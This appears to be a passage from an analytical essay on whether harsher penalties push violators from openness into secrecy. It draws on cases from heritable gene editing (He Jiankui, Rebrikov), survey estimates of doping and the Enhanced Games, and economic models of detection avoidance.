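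Scientific journals can discourage such a person without any criminal law. More than a year after the twins were born, He Jiankui's paper was still unpublished, and MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) describes the ethical quandary it posed for journals. A refusal to publish reduces the announcement gain, so a scientist who wants only fame has less reason to do the experiment. It does nothing to stop a clinic that earns money from the procedure and doesn't need to publish, though the clinic would have less reason to go public.

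### Denis Rebrikov asks first

The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov was interested in the same gene at the same time, but talked about his work from the start. He headed a genome-editing laboratory at Russia's largest state fertility clinic, in Moscow. In October 2018, about a month before the Chinese story broke, he told an audience of 500 in Kazan about his experiments on embryos that could not develop into babies. By February 2019 he was telling medical students that he wanted to create babies with an edited CCR5 gene, according to Cohen's *Embattled Russian scientist sharpens plans to create gene-edited babies*.

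The rest of the world found out on 10 June 2019 from a *Nature* article, which Scientific American reprinted as *Russian Biologist Plans More CRISPR-Edited Babies*. Rebrikov wanted to implant edited embryos in women with HIV who did not respond to standard drugs, possibly before the end of the year. Russian law prohibited most genetic engineering, but it was unclear whether or how anyone would apply it to embryos, and the rules on assisted reproduction didn't mention gene editing. He planned to ask three government agencies for approval, partly to lower his chance of punishment. But he was tempted to proceed before Russia clarified its rules, and told *Nature*, "I think I'm crazy enough to do it."

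He couldn't find suitable women, and in July he switched to inherited deafness. Many deaf people have the same mutation in both copies of the GJB2 gene. If both parents do, all their embryos will have it, so a clinic cannot select an unaffected embryo, as it can for most inherited diseases. With help from a Moscow hearing clinic, Rebrikov found five couples who were probably in this position. On 5 September he told the Russian magazine *N+1* that the first couple had joined and that he would apply to the health ministry in about a month.

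The couple soon stepped back. The woman told Loseva that they couldn't afford another maternity leave yet, and that she was waiting for a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the hearing nerve directly. A woman who appears to be the same person told Cohen more in *Deaf couple may edit embryo’s DNA to correct hearing mutation*. Hearing specialists had told her that a deaf child with an implant was better than a genetically modified one. Her husband was willing to go ahead, but she was undecided. She had not agreed to the hormone treatment needed to collect eggs, and would take part only if regulators approved.

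In October the health ministry said allowing such editing in clinical practice would be "premature and irresponsible". About a week later Rebrikov emailed *Nature* an update, according to Scientific American's *Russian “CRISPR Baby” Scientist Has Started Editing Genes in Human Eggs*. He had begun editing eggs from women without the deafness mutation, to look for unintended changes elsewhere in the DNA. He had put off his application to implant embryos and would "definitely not transfer an edited embryo without the permission of the regulator". He also described the couple's decision as a one-month pause and wrote as if the woman had already donated eggs, which contradicts what she told both reporters.

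The World Health Organization (WHO) had asked governments in August not to permit research on heritable editing. On 8 November, its expert committee on genome editing praised the Russian ministry's response as "reassuring" (Brennan, 2019, *WHO Commends Russian Response to Proposed Heritable Human Genome Editing*).

### Why Rebrikov held back

Rebrikov postponed an application but did not withdraw, and he carried on with the laboratory work. In 2020 he told New Scientist that he still planned to correct the GJB2 mutation "so that a hearing baby is born to a deaf couple" (quoted in Futurism's *Remember CRISPR Babies?*). The ministry had announced its general position before he applied, but it hadn't formally turned him down.

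In *News of the "deaf project"*, Spasskaya (2021) reports from a Moscow conference that his team was still far from treating anyone in May 2021. The researchers had no eggs with the deafness mutation, so they were practising by trying to introduce it into healthy embryos. Their editing tool cut the gene almost every time, but the embryos' cells rarely repaired the cut with the DNA the researchers supplied. In the first round, every embryo had lost one copy of chromosome 13 or a large piece of it. A member of the team estimated that they needed about two more years. Zou, Li and Tao (2025) wrote in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* that he had not created a gene-edited baby because he lacked official approval.

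The timing suggests that the ministry's position influenced him. In June he was tempted to act before the rules were clear, and in October, just after the ministry stated its position, he ruled that out. He may have changed his mind somewhat earlier, since he told Bloomberg in September that he wanted to follow internationally agreed rules. The ministry's position also mattered indirectly, because at least one potential mother would not take part without approval.

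Pressure from colleagues doesn't seem to have changed Rebrikov's mind. Doudna called the June plan "disappointing and unsettling", and in September Sergey Kutsev, the health ministry's chief genetics adviser, appealed to the first couple to withdraw. Rebrikov dismissed the criticism and suggested that some of it came from religious scientists with "cockroaches in their brains", a Russian expression for muddled thinking. His critics may have had more influence on the ministry than on him, because Kutsev advised it. The first couple's hesitation was not decisive in 2019, because he was talking to four others, but by 2021 the shortage of suitable eggs was a real obstacle.

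The technical problems alone could explain the outcome. In 2019 Rebrikov said he was about a month away from testing the method, but two years later it still didn't work. Even with a permit, he could not have implanted an embryo without taking enormous risks with a child. So it is impossible to know whether he would have obeyed a refusal if he had had a working method and a willing couple.

Fear of punishment played some part, since he had mentioned it as a reason to seek approval. But the He Jiankui verdict cannot have caused him to hold back in October, because it came more than two months later. By then he knew only that He Jiankui had lost his university post and his company and was under investigation by Chinese authorities. He faced no definite penalty in Russia. Igor Korobko, a ministry official, told Cohen that the work could fall under existing rules against creating embryos for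 research but that for now "It's not prohibited", although he doubted that an ethics committee would approve a trial.

Rebrikov's case therefore neither confirms nor refutes the argument that punishment leads to hiding. He declared a plan, asked for permission and, as far as anyone has shown, broke no rule. People who ask for permission are also more likely than others to accept the answer. His case does show that announcing a plan can bring attention without any breach. Mikhail Skoblov, a geneticist who opposed the project, complained that Rebrikov couldn't lose, because if the ministry refused, he could say he had done his part and blame the officials. Going public also made it harder for Rebrikov to go ahead secretly later, because reporters and colleagues around the world would now notice an unexplained pregnancy at his clinic.

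Comparing Rebrikov with He Jiankui also gives reason to doubt that penalties are the main influence on openness. Neither man faced a clear criminal penalty for his plan, yet He Jiankui hid his work and Rebrikov discussed his with reporters. The difference may be due to their characters, or to Rebrikov deciding months later, after seeing what happened to He Jiankui.

### Moving to another country

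Researchers who move the work to a country without the rule can announce it openly, so they gain recognition as well as the benefits they would get from doing it in secret. Relocation is therefore especially attractive to people who want recognition, the group that harsh penalties should otherwise stop.

Suppose that, for the invented violators in the threshold model, moving abroad reduces the benefit of the act by 3 units and the new country imposes no penalty. The recognition-seeker, who previously gave up once severity passed 10, now moves once it passes 3. The performance-seeker still starts hiding at 2.5 but moves at 5. Neither ever abstains, however harsh the law at home becomes. In reality, moving might remove the whole benefit of the act, or the new country might change its rules, but lawmakers who ignore this option will overestimate what severity can achieve.

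Fertility medicine already has an example. In 2016 New Scientist revealed that John Zhang, who runs a fertility centre in New York, had created the first baby with DNA from three people, one of them an egg donor. He did the work in Mexico because the United States did not allow it. Cohen describes a later advertising video in which Zhang recommends the technique to older women but doesn't mention Mexico. Zhang could therefore use one procedure performed abroad to attract customers at home, without having to emigrate or close his American business.

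He Jiankui considered something similar. In August 2017 he asked an American consultant to find investors for a company in "genetic medical tourism", based in China or Thailand, where he thought regulators might be friendlier. He dropped out of the planned investor meetings in January 2018. A year after first approaching the consultant, he met Zhang in New York to discuss a joint clinic in China. A source told Cohen that the two later presented the idea to officials in Hainan, who hoped to make the island province a centre for medical tourism. Zhang confirmed that they had discussed a clinic but denied any part in editing the twins.

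Some critics see He Jiankui's original experiment as a case of "ethical dumping", in which researchers move work to countries with weaker rules because stricter countries would reject it. His American training and contacts make that plausible, though he had lived in China since 2012 and had good reasons to work there. Zou and colleagues also cite a 2020 survey of 96 countries, which found that 70 had clear policies against creating edited babies and none allowed it. The rules in the other 26 were less clear. In May 2024 South Africa's health department issued guidelines that Zou and colleagues consider more encouraging than those of other countries.

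The public learns more when a company moves abroad than when it hides, but the authorities may not be much better off. If the company openly edits embryos in another country, regulators at home will know who is doing it and perhaps how, but will have no power to inspect the clinic. They could forbid companies to advertise the service at home, which would reduce the company's gain from publicity. They could also make it an offence for residents to take part abroad, but that would push customers towards secrecy.

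### Companies, better tools and the next violator

In August 2025 a company called Manhattan Project became the first to say publicly that it intended to try to create gene-edited babies. Its founder, the biotech entrepreneur Cathy Tie, wants to do this "in the light, with transparency" (Michigan Public, 2025). US regulations prohibit this, but some observers thought the Trump administration might relax them. A new company needs investors and eventually customers, so it can hardly keep its purpose secret. Like Rebrikov, Tie has announced a plan without breaking a rule, and she has a commercial reason to hope the rule changes before she carries it out.

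The technical obstacles that held Rebrikov back may also be getting smaller. In a June 2026 preprint, US scientists reported editing embryos with base editing, a more precise technique that changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands (Dattaro, 2026, *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*). Rebrikov's team had found that such cuts can destroy large pieces of a chromosome. The scientists did not intend the embryos for pregnancies, so they did not commit the kind of breach He Jiankui did. But if base editing proves safer, technical problems will deter fewer people, and restraint will depend more on law and professional norms.

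After He Jiankui's announcement, many scientists renewed their calls for an international moratorium, and in 2019 a group that included the CRISPR pioneers Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed one in *Nature*. The organisers of the Hong Kong summit had declined to call for a ban. Alta Charo, a bioethicist who contributed to an influential 2017 report that also didn't call for one, doubts that a moratorium would have stopped He Jiankui. She may be right, since he ignored existing Chinese prohibitions. A moratorium could still influence the journals, investors and clinics whose help someone like him would need.

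He Jiankui's second pregnancy probably produced a third edited child. *Human genome editing* gives August 2019 as the expected month of birth but calls it unconfirmed, while an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society counts three babies. Nobody can say with confidence whether other people have tried in secret, and a lack of announcements would not show that nobody has. The twins' case suggests that secrecy is difficult but possible. The work required embryologists, doctors and several couples, and about sixty outsiders had some idea of what was happening, yet the story came out only because of an entry in a public register. In response, *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (Schaefer, Labude and colleagues, 2020) proposes a channel through which people with such knowledge could report it.

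Whatever the penalty, future violators may gain less recognition by announcing their work. He Jiankui was already the first to create a gene-edited baby. Someone else could be the first to prevent a particular disease, but each new claim is likely to attract less attention. The benefit to parents doesn't shrink in the same way. A deaf couple who want a hearing child would gain as much from the hundredth successful procedure as from the first, and a clinic could charge them for it without telling anyone else.

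Parents may even prefer that nobody finds out. The deaf woman who considered joining Rebrikov's project had heard that she and her husband would become famous if they were the first. She told Cohen that she didn't want to be well known and "have people bother me".

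## Doping: a breach that pays in secret

Athletes who dope keep the benefit only if they aren't caught, whereas a deaf couple with an edited child would keep theirs even if reporters found out. Anti-doping authorities cancel the results of athletes they catch and take back medals and prize money, so those athletes lose what they took the drugs for, even before any ban.

In the model of announcing and hiding, this makes the announcement gain, A, negative. If the performance-seeker loses the whole gain of 10 by disclosing, A is −10 and the silencing threshold falls from 2.5 to about −11, so this athlete hides even when the penalty is zero. Athletes like this would still not confess if a sport abolished every ban but kept cancelling results. The stopping threshold stays at 45.

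Dopers therefore have enough reason to keep quiet today without longer bans. Doping is more useful for studying what happens once violators are hiding, because sport has inspected athletes for decades and researchers have tried several times to count the breaches that inspectors miss.

### From open talk to four-year bans

Some professional cyclists once talked openly about drugs. Jacques Anquetil, who won the Tour de France five times between 1957 and 1964, said publicly that he and other riders took stimulants. France and Belgium passed laws against doping in sport in 1965. When officials first tested riders at the Tour, in 1966, the riders protested the next day by getting off their bicycles and walking. Anquetil kept talking publicly about drugs. In 1967 he broke the record for the distance cycled in an hour but refused to give a urine sample at the track, and cycling's international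 federation did not recognise the record.

So the first bans did not immediately silence riders, which fits the idea that violators speak openly while they expect little punishment. The evidence is thin, though, because Anquetil was an outspoken champion near the end of his career, and nobody knows how many younger riders had already decided to say nothing. His lost record also shows that a rider could already forfeit a result over a drug test, whatever the law did to him afterwards.

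The International Olympic Committee introduced drug tests at the 1968 Games. The World Anti-Doping Code, the rulebook that most international sports share, took effect in 2004 with a standard ban of two years for a first serious violation. Since 2015 the standard ban for intentional doping has been four years. Mile A Minute's *Swiss tribunal rejects Knighton appeal, upholds four-year doping ban* (2026) reports that Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court upheld one such ban on 4 December.

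The effect of longer bans is hard to isolate in the years around 2015 because detection was changing too. Testing programmes had become more sophisticated, and in 2009 the authorities had introduced a way of detecting blood doping without finding any drug. If doping has become rarer, longer bans, better tests or both may be the reason. There was also very little open talk about doping left by 2015 for longer bans to suppress.

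### Asking athletes without learning who doped

About 1 percent of drug tests come back positive each year. That could mean that few athletes dope or that most dopers pass the tests. To find out which, researchers have to ask the athletes, who have a strong reason to lie.

*Randomized response estimates for doping and illicit drug use in elite athletes* (Striegel, Ulrich and Simon, 2010) compared three sources for German athletes. Of 25,437 official tests, 0.81 percent were positive. On an ordinary anonymous questionnaire, only 0.20 percent of 1,394 athletes admitted to doping. But interviews with another 480, using a technique that hides each person's answer, produced an estimate of 6.8 percent, with a margin of error from 2.7 to 10.9 percent. The figures don't measure quite the same thing, because these 480 were junior squad members with an average age of 16 and were asked whether they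 had ever doped, whereas a test covers only a short period.

The same athletes were much franker about illegal drugs. Estimated illegal drug use was about 7 percent in both the questionnaire and the protected interview. The athletes would probably have hidden this too if they had lied about doping mainly for fear of legal punishment. Shame among teammates and the threat to a sporting career seem to matter more, though the athletes were not asked why they lied.

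The technique is called randomized response. Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, in *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, used a version of it at two competitions in 2011, the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. An athlete with a tablet computer went through these steps:

1. Think of someone close to you whose date of birth you know, and don't tell anyone who it is.
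2. If that person was born between the 1st and the 10th of a month, answer question A: was the birthday in the first half of the year?
3. If the person was born on any later day of the month, answer question B: have you knowingly broken anti-doping rules by using a prohibited substance or method in the last 12 months?
4. Press "yes" or "no".

Nobody but the athlete knows which question the answer belongs to, so a "yes" incriminates no one. The researchers do know the odds. About 67.1 percent of people will get the doping question, and about half of the rest will truthfully say yes to the birthday question. If λ is the share of all athletes who press "yes", the estimated share who doped is

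(λ − 0.329 × 0.5)/0.671

Suppose 1,000 athletes take part and 457 press "yes". About 329 of them got the birthday question, and about 165 of those would have said yes. That leaves 292 yeses from the 671 who got the doping question, or about 44 percent.

The protection makes the estimate less precise. At the World Championships, where 1,203 athletes answered, the margin of error was about 4 points either way. Asking the same number of people directly would have given a margin of about 3, assuming honest answers. That is a small loss if the alternative is a questionnaire on which almost everybody denies doping.

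More than 93 percent of the athletes approached agreed to take part, 2,167 in total. The first estimates of doping in the past year were 43.6 percent for the World Championships and 57.1 percent for the Pan-Arab Games. But some athletes had answered suspiciously fast. They had to press "yes" twice to start the survey, and a few may have kept pressing it without reading. When Ulrich and colleagues removed the fastest 30 percent or more, the estimates fell to 30–31 percent and 45–49 percent, which they treat as lower bounds. Dopers who lied despite the protection would have lowered the estimates further.

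Drug tests at the same events found far less doping. Two of the 440 athletes tested at the World Championships were positive (0.5 percent), as were 24 of the 670 tested at the Pan-Arab Games (3.6 percent).

### How far the estimates disagree

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) had commissioned a second survey at both events, using a different method. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) reported the results eleven years later, with estimates of 21.2 percent for the World Championships and 10.6 percent for the Pan-Arab Games. The second survey collected its own answers, although people sometimes describe it as a re-analysis of the first. At the World Championships the same athletes completed both surveys, and at the Pan-Arab Games the researchers assigned athletes to one or the other at random.

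In the second method, the athlete reads five statements and reports only how many are true. Four are about birthdays, each true for about half of people, and the fifth is an admission of doping. The average count should be 2 if no athletes had doped and 2.1 if a tenth had. *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) gives the actual averages as 1.80 and 1.95, which, taken literally, would mean that a negative share of athletes had doped.

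The two teams disagree about why the athletes' counts were wrong. Petróczi and colleagues assume that some athletes, including nearly a third of those at the World Championships, ignored their true count and picked a low number to look innocent. Ulrich and colleagues assume that athletes also lost count, since they had to add up the true statements in their heads. Applied to the same data, that assumption gives doping rates of at least 36.7 and 39.9 percent. Neither model is clearly better, since Petróczi's fits the answers from the World Championships more closely and Ulrich's fits those from the Pan-Arab Games more closely.

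| Method | World Championships 2011 | Pan-Arab Games 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug tests | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Birthday or doping question, all answers | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| Birthday or doping question, fastest answers removed | 30–31% | 45–49% |
| Counting true statements, Petróczi and colleagues' model | 21.2% | 10.6% |
| Counting true statements, Ulrich and colleagues' model | at least 36.7% | at least 39.9% |

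Answers to a control question cast doubt on the lowest figures. Athletes at the Pan-Arab Games were also asked about vitamins and other permitted supplements, which they had little reason to deny using. The first method found that 70 percent had used them, close to what other studies of elite athletes report, while Petróczi and colleagues' counting method found 8.6 percent. The counting method doesn't always give such a low figure for supplements. Petróczi and colleagues describe a later study by James and others in which both methods put the use of certain hormone-boosting supplements at around 60 percent. Even in that study, the two estimates for doping were 12.8 and 55.4 percent, and it isn't obvious which method to believe.

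Most other surveys give lower estimates than the 2011 headline figures. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) combines 34 studies with about 46,000 participants. It estimates that 22.6 percent of competitive athletes in studies covering several sports had ever doped, and 12.7 percent in studies of a single sport. Some of the team also worked on the lower 2011 estimates, so this isn't an independent check. Ulrich and colleagues object that most other surveys took place at regional or national events, where athletes may have less reason to dope than at a world championship.

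Blood samples provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes* estimates that 18 percent of endurance athletes at the 2011 World Championships were blood doping. This figure is compatible with either survey because it covers only one kind of doping and roughly a third of the competitors, but it is hard to reconcile with the 0.5 percent from the drug tests.

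In *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*, Davoren, Rulison and colleagues (2024) report an anonymous online survey from 2020 that asked athletes directly about doping. Between 6.5 and 9.2 percent of the 1,398 athletes reported using something prohibited in the previous year, depending on how the researchers counted inconsistent answers. The most common admission, at 4.2 percent, was cannabis use in competition, which is probably not what most people worry about when they think of doping. Only 2.9 percent reported using anything from the categories that include substances and methods with little use except doping. The direct questions may have missed a lot of doping, as the German questionnaire did.

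Davoren and colleagues also report that the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) sanctioned 32 of the 3,229 athletes it tested in 2021, about 1 percent. Dividing this by the survey figures gives a very rough estimate of q, the chance that a hidden violator is punished, of 11 to 15 percent a year, or about a third if only the 2.9 percent are counted as real dopers. The years don't match, some sanctioned athletes may have broken a rule by accident, and the true chance would be lower if some dopers denied it in the survey. Still, the estimate suggests that the risk is low in any one year but can add up over several. At 12 percent a year, an athlete who doped for five years would have a 47 percent chance of being punished at least once, if each year's risk were independent of the others.

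Sports bodies can be slow to disclose bad news too. Ulrich, Pope and colleagues waited nearly six years to publish their survey while WADA, athletics' world federation and the researchers negotiated over who had the authority to release it. The delay matters even if nobody was hiding anything, because a regulator may be embarrassed to learn how much doping it misses. It also made it harder to judge whether enforcement was improving. In 2023 Ulrich and colleagues were still suggesting that somebody repeat the survey to see whether doping had become less common.

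### The Biological Passport and smaller doses

A conventional test checks for a drug, so an athlete can pass by stopping the drug early enough. The Athlete Biological Passport, which anti-doping authorities launched in 2009, checks for the effects of doping. Its main target is blood doping, either with transfusions or with erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells and so carry more oxygen. Laboratories measure an athlete's blood repeatedly over months or years. Software uses the earlier readings to predict the range in which the next one should fall, and experts examine profiles that fall outside it. Comparing athletes mainly with themselves helps because blood varies a lot among healthy people.

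EssentiallySports' *Fred Kerley Gives Drastic Suggestion to Newest USADA Banned US Champion* describes the case of the American runner Jonah Koech. USADA took his blood on 30 July and 8 August 2025, shortly before and after he won a national title, then collected more samples to build up his profile. In February 2026 the passport's experts reported an adverse finding. After a panel judged his values highly atypical and consistent with blood doping, he received a three-year ban in August. The ban didn't require a laboratory to find a drug, but the process took a year.

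Athletes can respond by taking less. A small dose of EPO disturbs the blood values less than a large one and disappears from the body sooner. In 2011, Ashenden and colleagues reported that the passport's markers did not flag microdoses of EPO. So the passport may limit how much athletes can take without stopping them from doping.

Suppose the performance-seeker can also choose a small dose, which brings a gain of 6 instead of 10 but cuts the chance of punishment from 20 to 5 percent. Hiding still subtracts 1 from the gain. At severity S, the full dose is worth 9 − 0.2S and the small dose 5 − 0.05S. The athlete takes the full dose up to a severity of about 27, then switches to the small one and stops doping only at 100; without that option, 45 was enough. If the harm depends on the size of the dose, the switch may still be an improvement, but a count of violators would show no change.

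It is uncertain whether this has happened across elite sport. Surveys estimate how many athletes doped, not how much they took. The blood samples suggest that doping among endurance athletes fell from 18 percent at the 2011 World Championships to 15 percent in 2013, a difference that could easily be chance. This is consistent with many athletes cutting their doses and few stopping, but also with the passport having little effect on doses or on the number of athletes doping.

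### Discounts for talking, penalties for dodging tests

The Code offers shorter bans to people who admit a violation or help to catch someone else. In a June 2026 case, the retired American sprinter Monzavous Edwards got a shorter ban for doing both. He had introduced another sprinter, Marvin Bracy-Williams, to a man he believed was a doctor so that Bracy-Williams could get testosterone. Edwards faced a four-year ban, but got one year off for admitting the violation and accepting the sanction within 20 days of being charged, and another for helping investigators (EssentiallySports' *USADA Issues 2-Year-Ban on Ex-100m Sprinter Over Involvement in Doping Case* (2026)). He still had to give up all his results since the date of the violation, along with any medals and prizes (Pulse Sports' *Former US Sprinter Accepts Two-Year Doping Ban* (2026)).

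The assistance seems to have been valuable. Federal investigators were pursuing the supplier, Paul Askew, who pleaded guilty in May 2026. But the case had begun with a whistleblower's tip to USADA in early 2024, which led to a targeted test of Bracy-Williams. Nobody involved in the doping came forward unprompted. The 20-day rule can't encourage people to do so, because it applies only after the authorities have brought a charge. It spares the authorities a hearing and perhaps a long appeal.

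The Code does have a separate rule for athletes who confess before there is any other evidence, which can cut a ban by up to half. Most of them would still do better by staying silent. Someone facing four years would get at least two by confessing, while with a 12 percent chance of being caught, the expected ban for staying silent is under six months. Based on the length of the ban alone, confessing would make sense only if the athlete thought the chance of being caught was above 50 percent, as the theory of self-reporting also implies. Athletes who confess also lose their results. A few may confess anyway out of guilt, or because they expect a teammate to talk first. Individual cases like Edwards's don't show how often athletes use any of these reductions.

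The authorities also punish athletes who make testing impossible. Top athletes have to say where they will be for at least one hour every day, so that testers can arrive unannounced. Three failures within 12 months count as a violation, with a ban of one to two years for a first offence. An athlete who expects to fail a test might therefore prefer to miss it, since a single missed test carries no ban, while a positive result can bring four years. Refusing a test outright is riskier. EssentiallySports reports that the Kenyan runner Kibiwott Kandie was banned for seven years after refusing to give a sample. Missed tests do not prove doping. Fred Kerley, a former 100 metres world champion, is serving a two-year ban for missing three, and the tribunal found him negligent and partly reckless.

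The case of Bracy-Williams shows the limits of harsher penalties. Reuters' *US sprinter Bracy-Williams suspended for 12 years for whereabouts failures* (2026) reports that he was 32 and already serving a 45-month ban when USADA added 12 years for three more missed tests, which made up his third violation. He told the agency the same day that he intended to retire. Two weeks earlier, he had come third in a 100-metre race in Las Vegas where the organisers allowed drugs.

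### The Enhanced Games

That race was part of the Enhanced Games, held on 24 May 2026, where swimmers, sprinters and weightlifters could use substances that other competitions prohibit. The entrepreneurs Aron D'Souza and Maximilian Martin founded the event in 2023. Winners received $250,000, and beating a world record could earn them up to $1 million more. Only the Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev beat one. He swam the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, against the official record of 20.88, but his time will not be recognised as a record. According to SRF's *Rekord wird nicht anerkannt*, he may also have benefited from a type of swimsuit that swimming's authorities have banned since 2010.

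Athletes at the Enhanced Games could disclose doping without losing their results, and many did. *Enhanced Games 2026* (Mata, 2026) reports that the British swimmer Ben Proud openly committed to doping. *ESPN's E60 Documentary Examines The Enhanced Games And The Impact Of PEDs* (Pelshaw, 2026) describes a film crew that followed several athletes, including the American swimmer Cody Miller, through training in Abu Dhabi while they used drugs, which would amount to a filmed confession in ordinary competition.

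Openness about doping also has commercial value at the Enhanced Games. Outlook India's *Enhanced Games 2026* (2026) describes a plan to turn the company into an online pharmacy that sells performance enhancers under medical supervision. A record can't advertise those products if the athlete hides having used them. Announcing drug use therefore brings a gain that it never brought in the Olympics.

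Even so, the organisers released figures only for the group. They said that 38 of the 42 competitors had doped, but not what each athlete took or in what amounts. Reason's *The Enhanced Games Proved Enhancement Works But Youth Works Better* (2026) lists the group figures as 91 percent for testosterone, 79 percent for growth hormone and 41 percent for EPO. Before the event, Church, in *World Aquatics to ban participants of controversial Enhanced Games*, reported that athletes would not be tested or have to declare their drugs. Lifting a ban removes one reason for secrecy, but it doesn't create a duty to disclose. Athletes might still want to protect their privacy or keep a successful regimen from rivals.

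The lack of testing made it hard to confirm who was clean. Kerley won the men's 100 metres, Tristan Evelyn won the women's, and the swimmer Hunter Armstrong won the 50 metres backstroke. All three said they had taken nothing, and spectators had only their word for it. They may well be telling the truth, since nobody there had a reason to hide drug use from the organisers. But some of them might want to return to ordinary competition, where an admission could hurt them.

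The promoters benefit from high estimates of hidden doping. *Health and Performance Challenges in the Era of Human Enhancement* notes that the event's promotional material refers to widespread secret use, as if the Games only made public what athletes already do. Reason repeats the 44 percent figure from 2011 without mentioning the lower estimate from the same championships. If the true figure is nearer 10 or 20 percent, most athletes are obeying the ban, and lifting it would pressure them to start taking drugs.

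Outside bodies set their own penalties for taking part. On 3 June 2025, almost a year before the event, World Aquatics (2025), swimming's international governing body, approved a bylaw against people who enable doped sport. Anyone who supports, endorses or participates in such an event becomes ineligible for World Aquatics competitions and positions, according to BBC's *World Aquatics to ban anyone from Enhanced Games*. Besides athletes, the bylaw covers people such as coaches, training partners, doctors and physiotherapists, according to Swimming World's *In Light of Enhanced Games, World Aquatics Approves Bylaw*. D'Souza replied that the ban was about "protecting a monopoly".

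The penalty affects some people much more than others. The Nightly's *Australia's Enhanced Games duo James Magnussen and Brett Hawke* points out that it would hardly affect Magnussen, who had retired from competitive swimming in 2018, but could hurt Hawke, who was working as a coach. Kerley was already suspended from athletics and had little to lose by racing. People with little to lose are the most likely to join, so the openness in Las Vegas is weak evidence of how a swimmer in mid-career would behave if the ban were lifted everywhere.

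For a swimmer who still wants to compete at world championships, the bylaw makes openness the riskier choice. If he dopes in secret, he risks a long ban but will probably get through the year unpunished. If he enters the Enhanced Games, World Aquatics knows at once, and the bylaw as worded makes him ineligible even if he never takes a drug. The rule adds a penalty for taking part in public but does nothing to raise the chance of catching secret dopers. World Aquatics may still have good reasons to keep its athletes away from an event that promotes drugs to the public.

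It hasn't ended interest in the event. In *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games, Getting Paid* (Stewart, 2026), Armstrong said that eight members of the national team, including world champions and Olympic gold medallists, had asked how to enter the next Games.

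## What research on law enforcement says about penalties and hiding

An athlete who switches to smaller doses of a drug gives up some of the benefit for a lower chance of getting caught. Drivers, companies and thieves also lower their chances of getting caught, mostly by spending money and effort, and economists have modelled how penalties affect these choices. Nearly all of this work concerns offenders who gain nothing from publicity, so it is most useful for predicting what violators do once they stop talking openly about their violations.

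### High fines and few police

Most economic work on law enforcement builds on *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), first published in 1968. Becker adds up the harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of the punishments. A fine costs society almost nothing, because the treasury gains what the offender loses. Prison hurts the offender and also costs taxpayers money.

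The advice to fine more and inspect less follows if offenders care only about the expected penalty. A government can then keep raising fines and spending less on police and courts, with no increase in offences, until the fine is enormous and the chance of conviction is close to zero.

Becker did not think this would always be the best policy. People with judicial experience commonly believed that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. In his model, that is true only if offenders like taking risks. A government facing such offenders should keep the chance of conviction well above zero. He also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh. But he thought the savings could explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts severely while catching few offenders. Longer sentences for the few who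 are caught are a less obvious expense to taxpayers than more police.

In Becker's model, the chance of conviction depends on what the government spends, and offenders do nothing to change that chance. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, argues that legal theorists have long treated evidence as something investigators uncover and have paid too little attention to how violators hide it.

### Offenders who pay for secrecy

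Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, models offenders who can spend money or effort to lower their chance of getting caught, and finds that the highest possible fine is then not necessarily the best one. Raising the fine then wastes resources, because offenders spend more on hiding and nobody gains from that spending.

A simple example shows how this works. Let F be the fine, a the amount an offender spends on hiding, and p(a) the chance of getting caught after spending it. The offender wants to make the total expected cost as small as possible:

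p(a)F + a

Suppose that p(a) = 0.5/(1 + a). Someone who makes no effort has a 50 percent chance of getting caught, and someone who spends 1 has a 25 percent chance. The offender should keep spending until one more unit would save only one unit of expected fine, which happens when

0.5F/(1 + a)² = 1

Solving this gives a = √(F/2) − 1 for fines above 2, which makes the total cost of offending √(2F) − 1. For smaller fines, hiding isn't worthwhile.

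| Fine | Spending on hiding | Chance of getting caught | Expected fine | Total cost of offending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 25% | 2 | 3 |
| 32 | 3 | 12.5% | 4 | 7 |
| 128 | 7 | 6.25% | 8 | 15 |

Each time the fine quadruples, the chance of catching an offender halves. The harsher fine still deters more people. Someone who would gain 5 from the offence goes ahead at a fine of 8 but not at 32. But hiding makes the increase much less effective. Raising the fine from 8 to 32 raises the expected cost of offending from 3 to 7, whereas it would rise from 4 to 16 if nobody could hide.

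If 100 people's gains from the offence are spread evenly between 0 and 10, a fine of 8 leaves 70 of them offending, and the police catch 17 or 18. At a fine of 32, 30 offend and the police catch about 4. Offences have fallen by 57 percent, but offences known to the police have fallen by 79 percent, so the higher fine looks more successful than it is. Total spending on hiding has also risen from 70 units to 90, even though there are 40 fewer offenders.

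That waste is why Malik is doubtful about very high fines. The waste matters most for minor offences. If each offence does great harm, preventing 40 of them is easily worth another 20 units of wasted effort. For prohibitions meant to prevent disasters, the more serious drawback is that the remaining violators are harder to find.

Offenders can also hide what they gained instead of what they did, for instance by moving money somewhere a court cannot seize it. *Too much or not enough crimes?* models this and finds that the highest possible fine is still best, although raising the maximum may increase or decrease the number of crimes. The case against extreme fines therefore depends partly on what offenders can hide.

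### Can a harsher penalty cause more offences?

Raising the fine for a single offence cannot make offending cheaper for the offender, provided that policing stays the same. Stanley (1995) proves this in *Radar Detectors, Fixed and Variable Costs of Crime*. An offender could hide just as much under a low fine as he would under a high one, and his total cost would be no higher. His cheapest way of offending under the low fine therefore can't cost more than his cheapest way under the high fine. A higher fine may lead him to hide so much better that the expected fine falls, but the expected fine plus the cost of hiding never falls.

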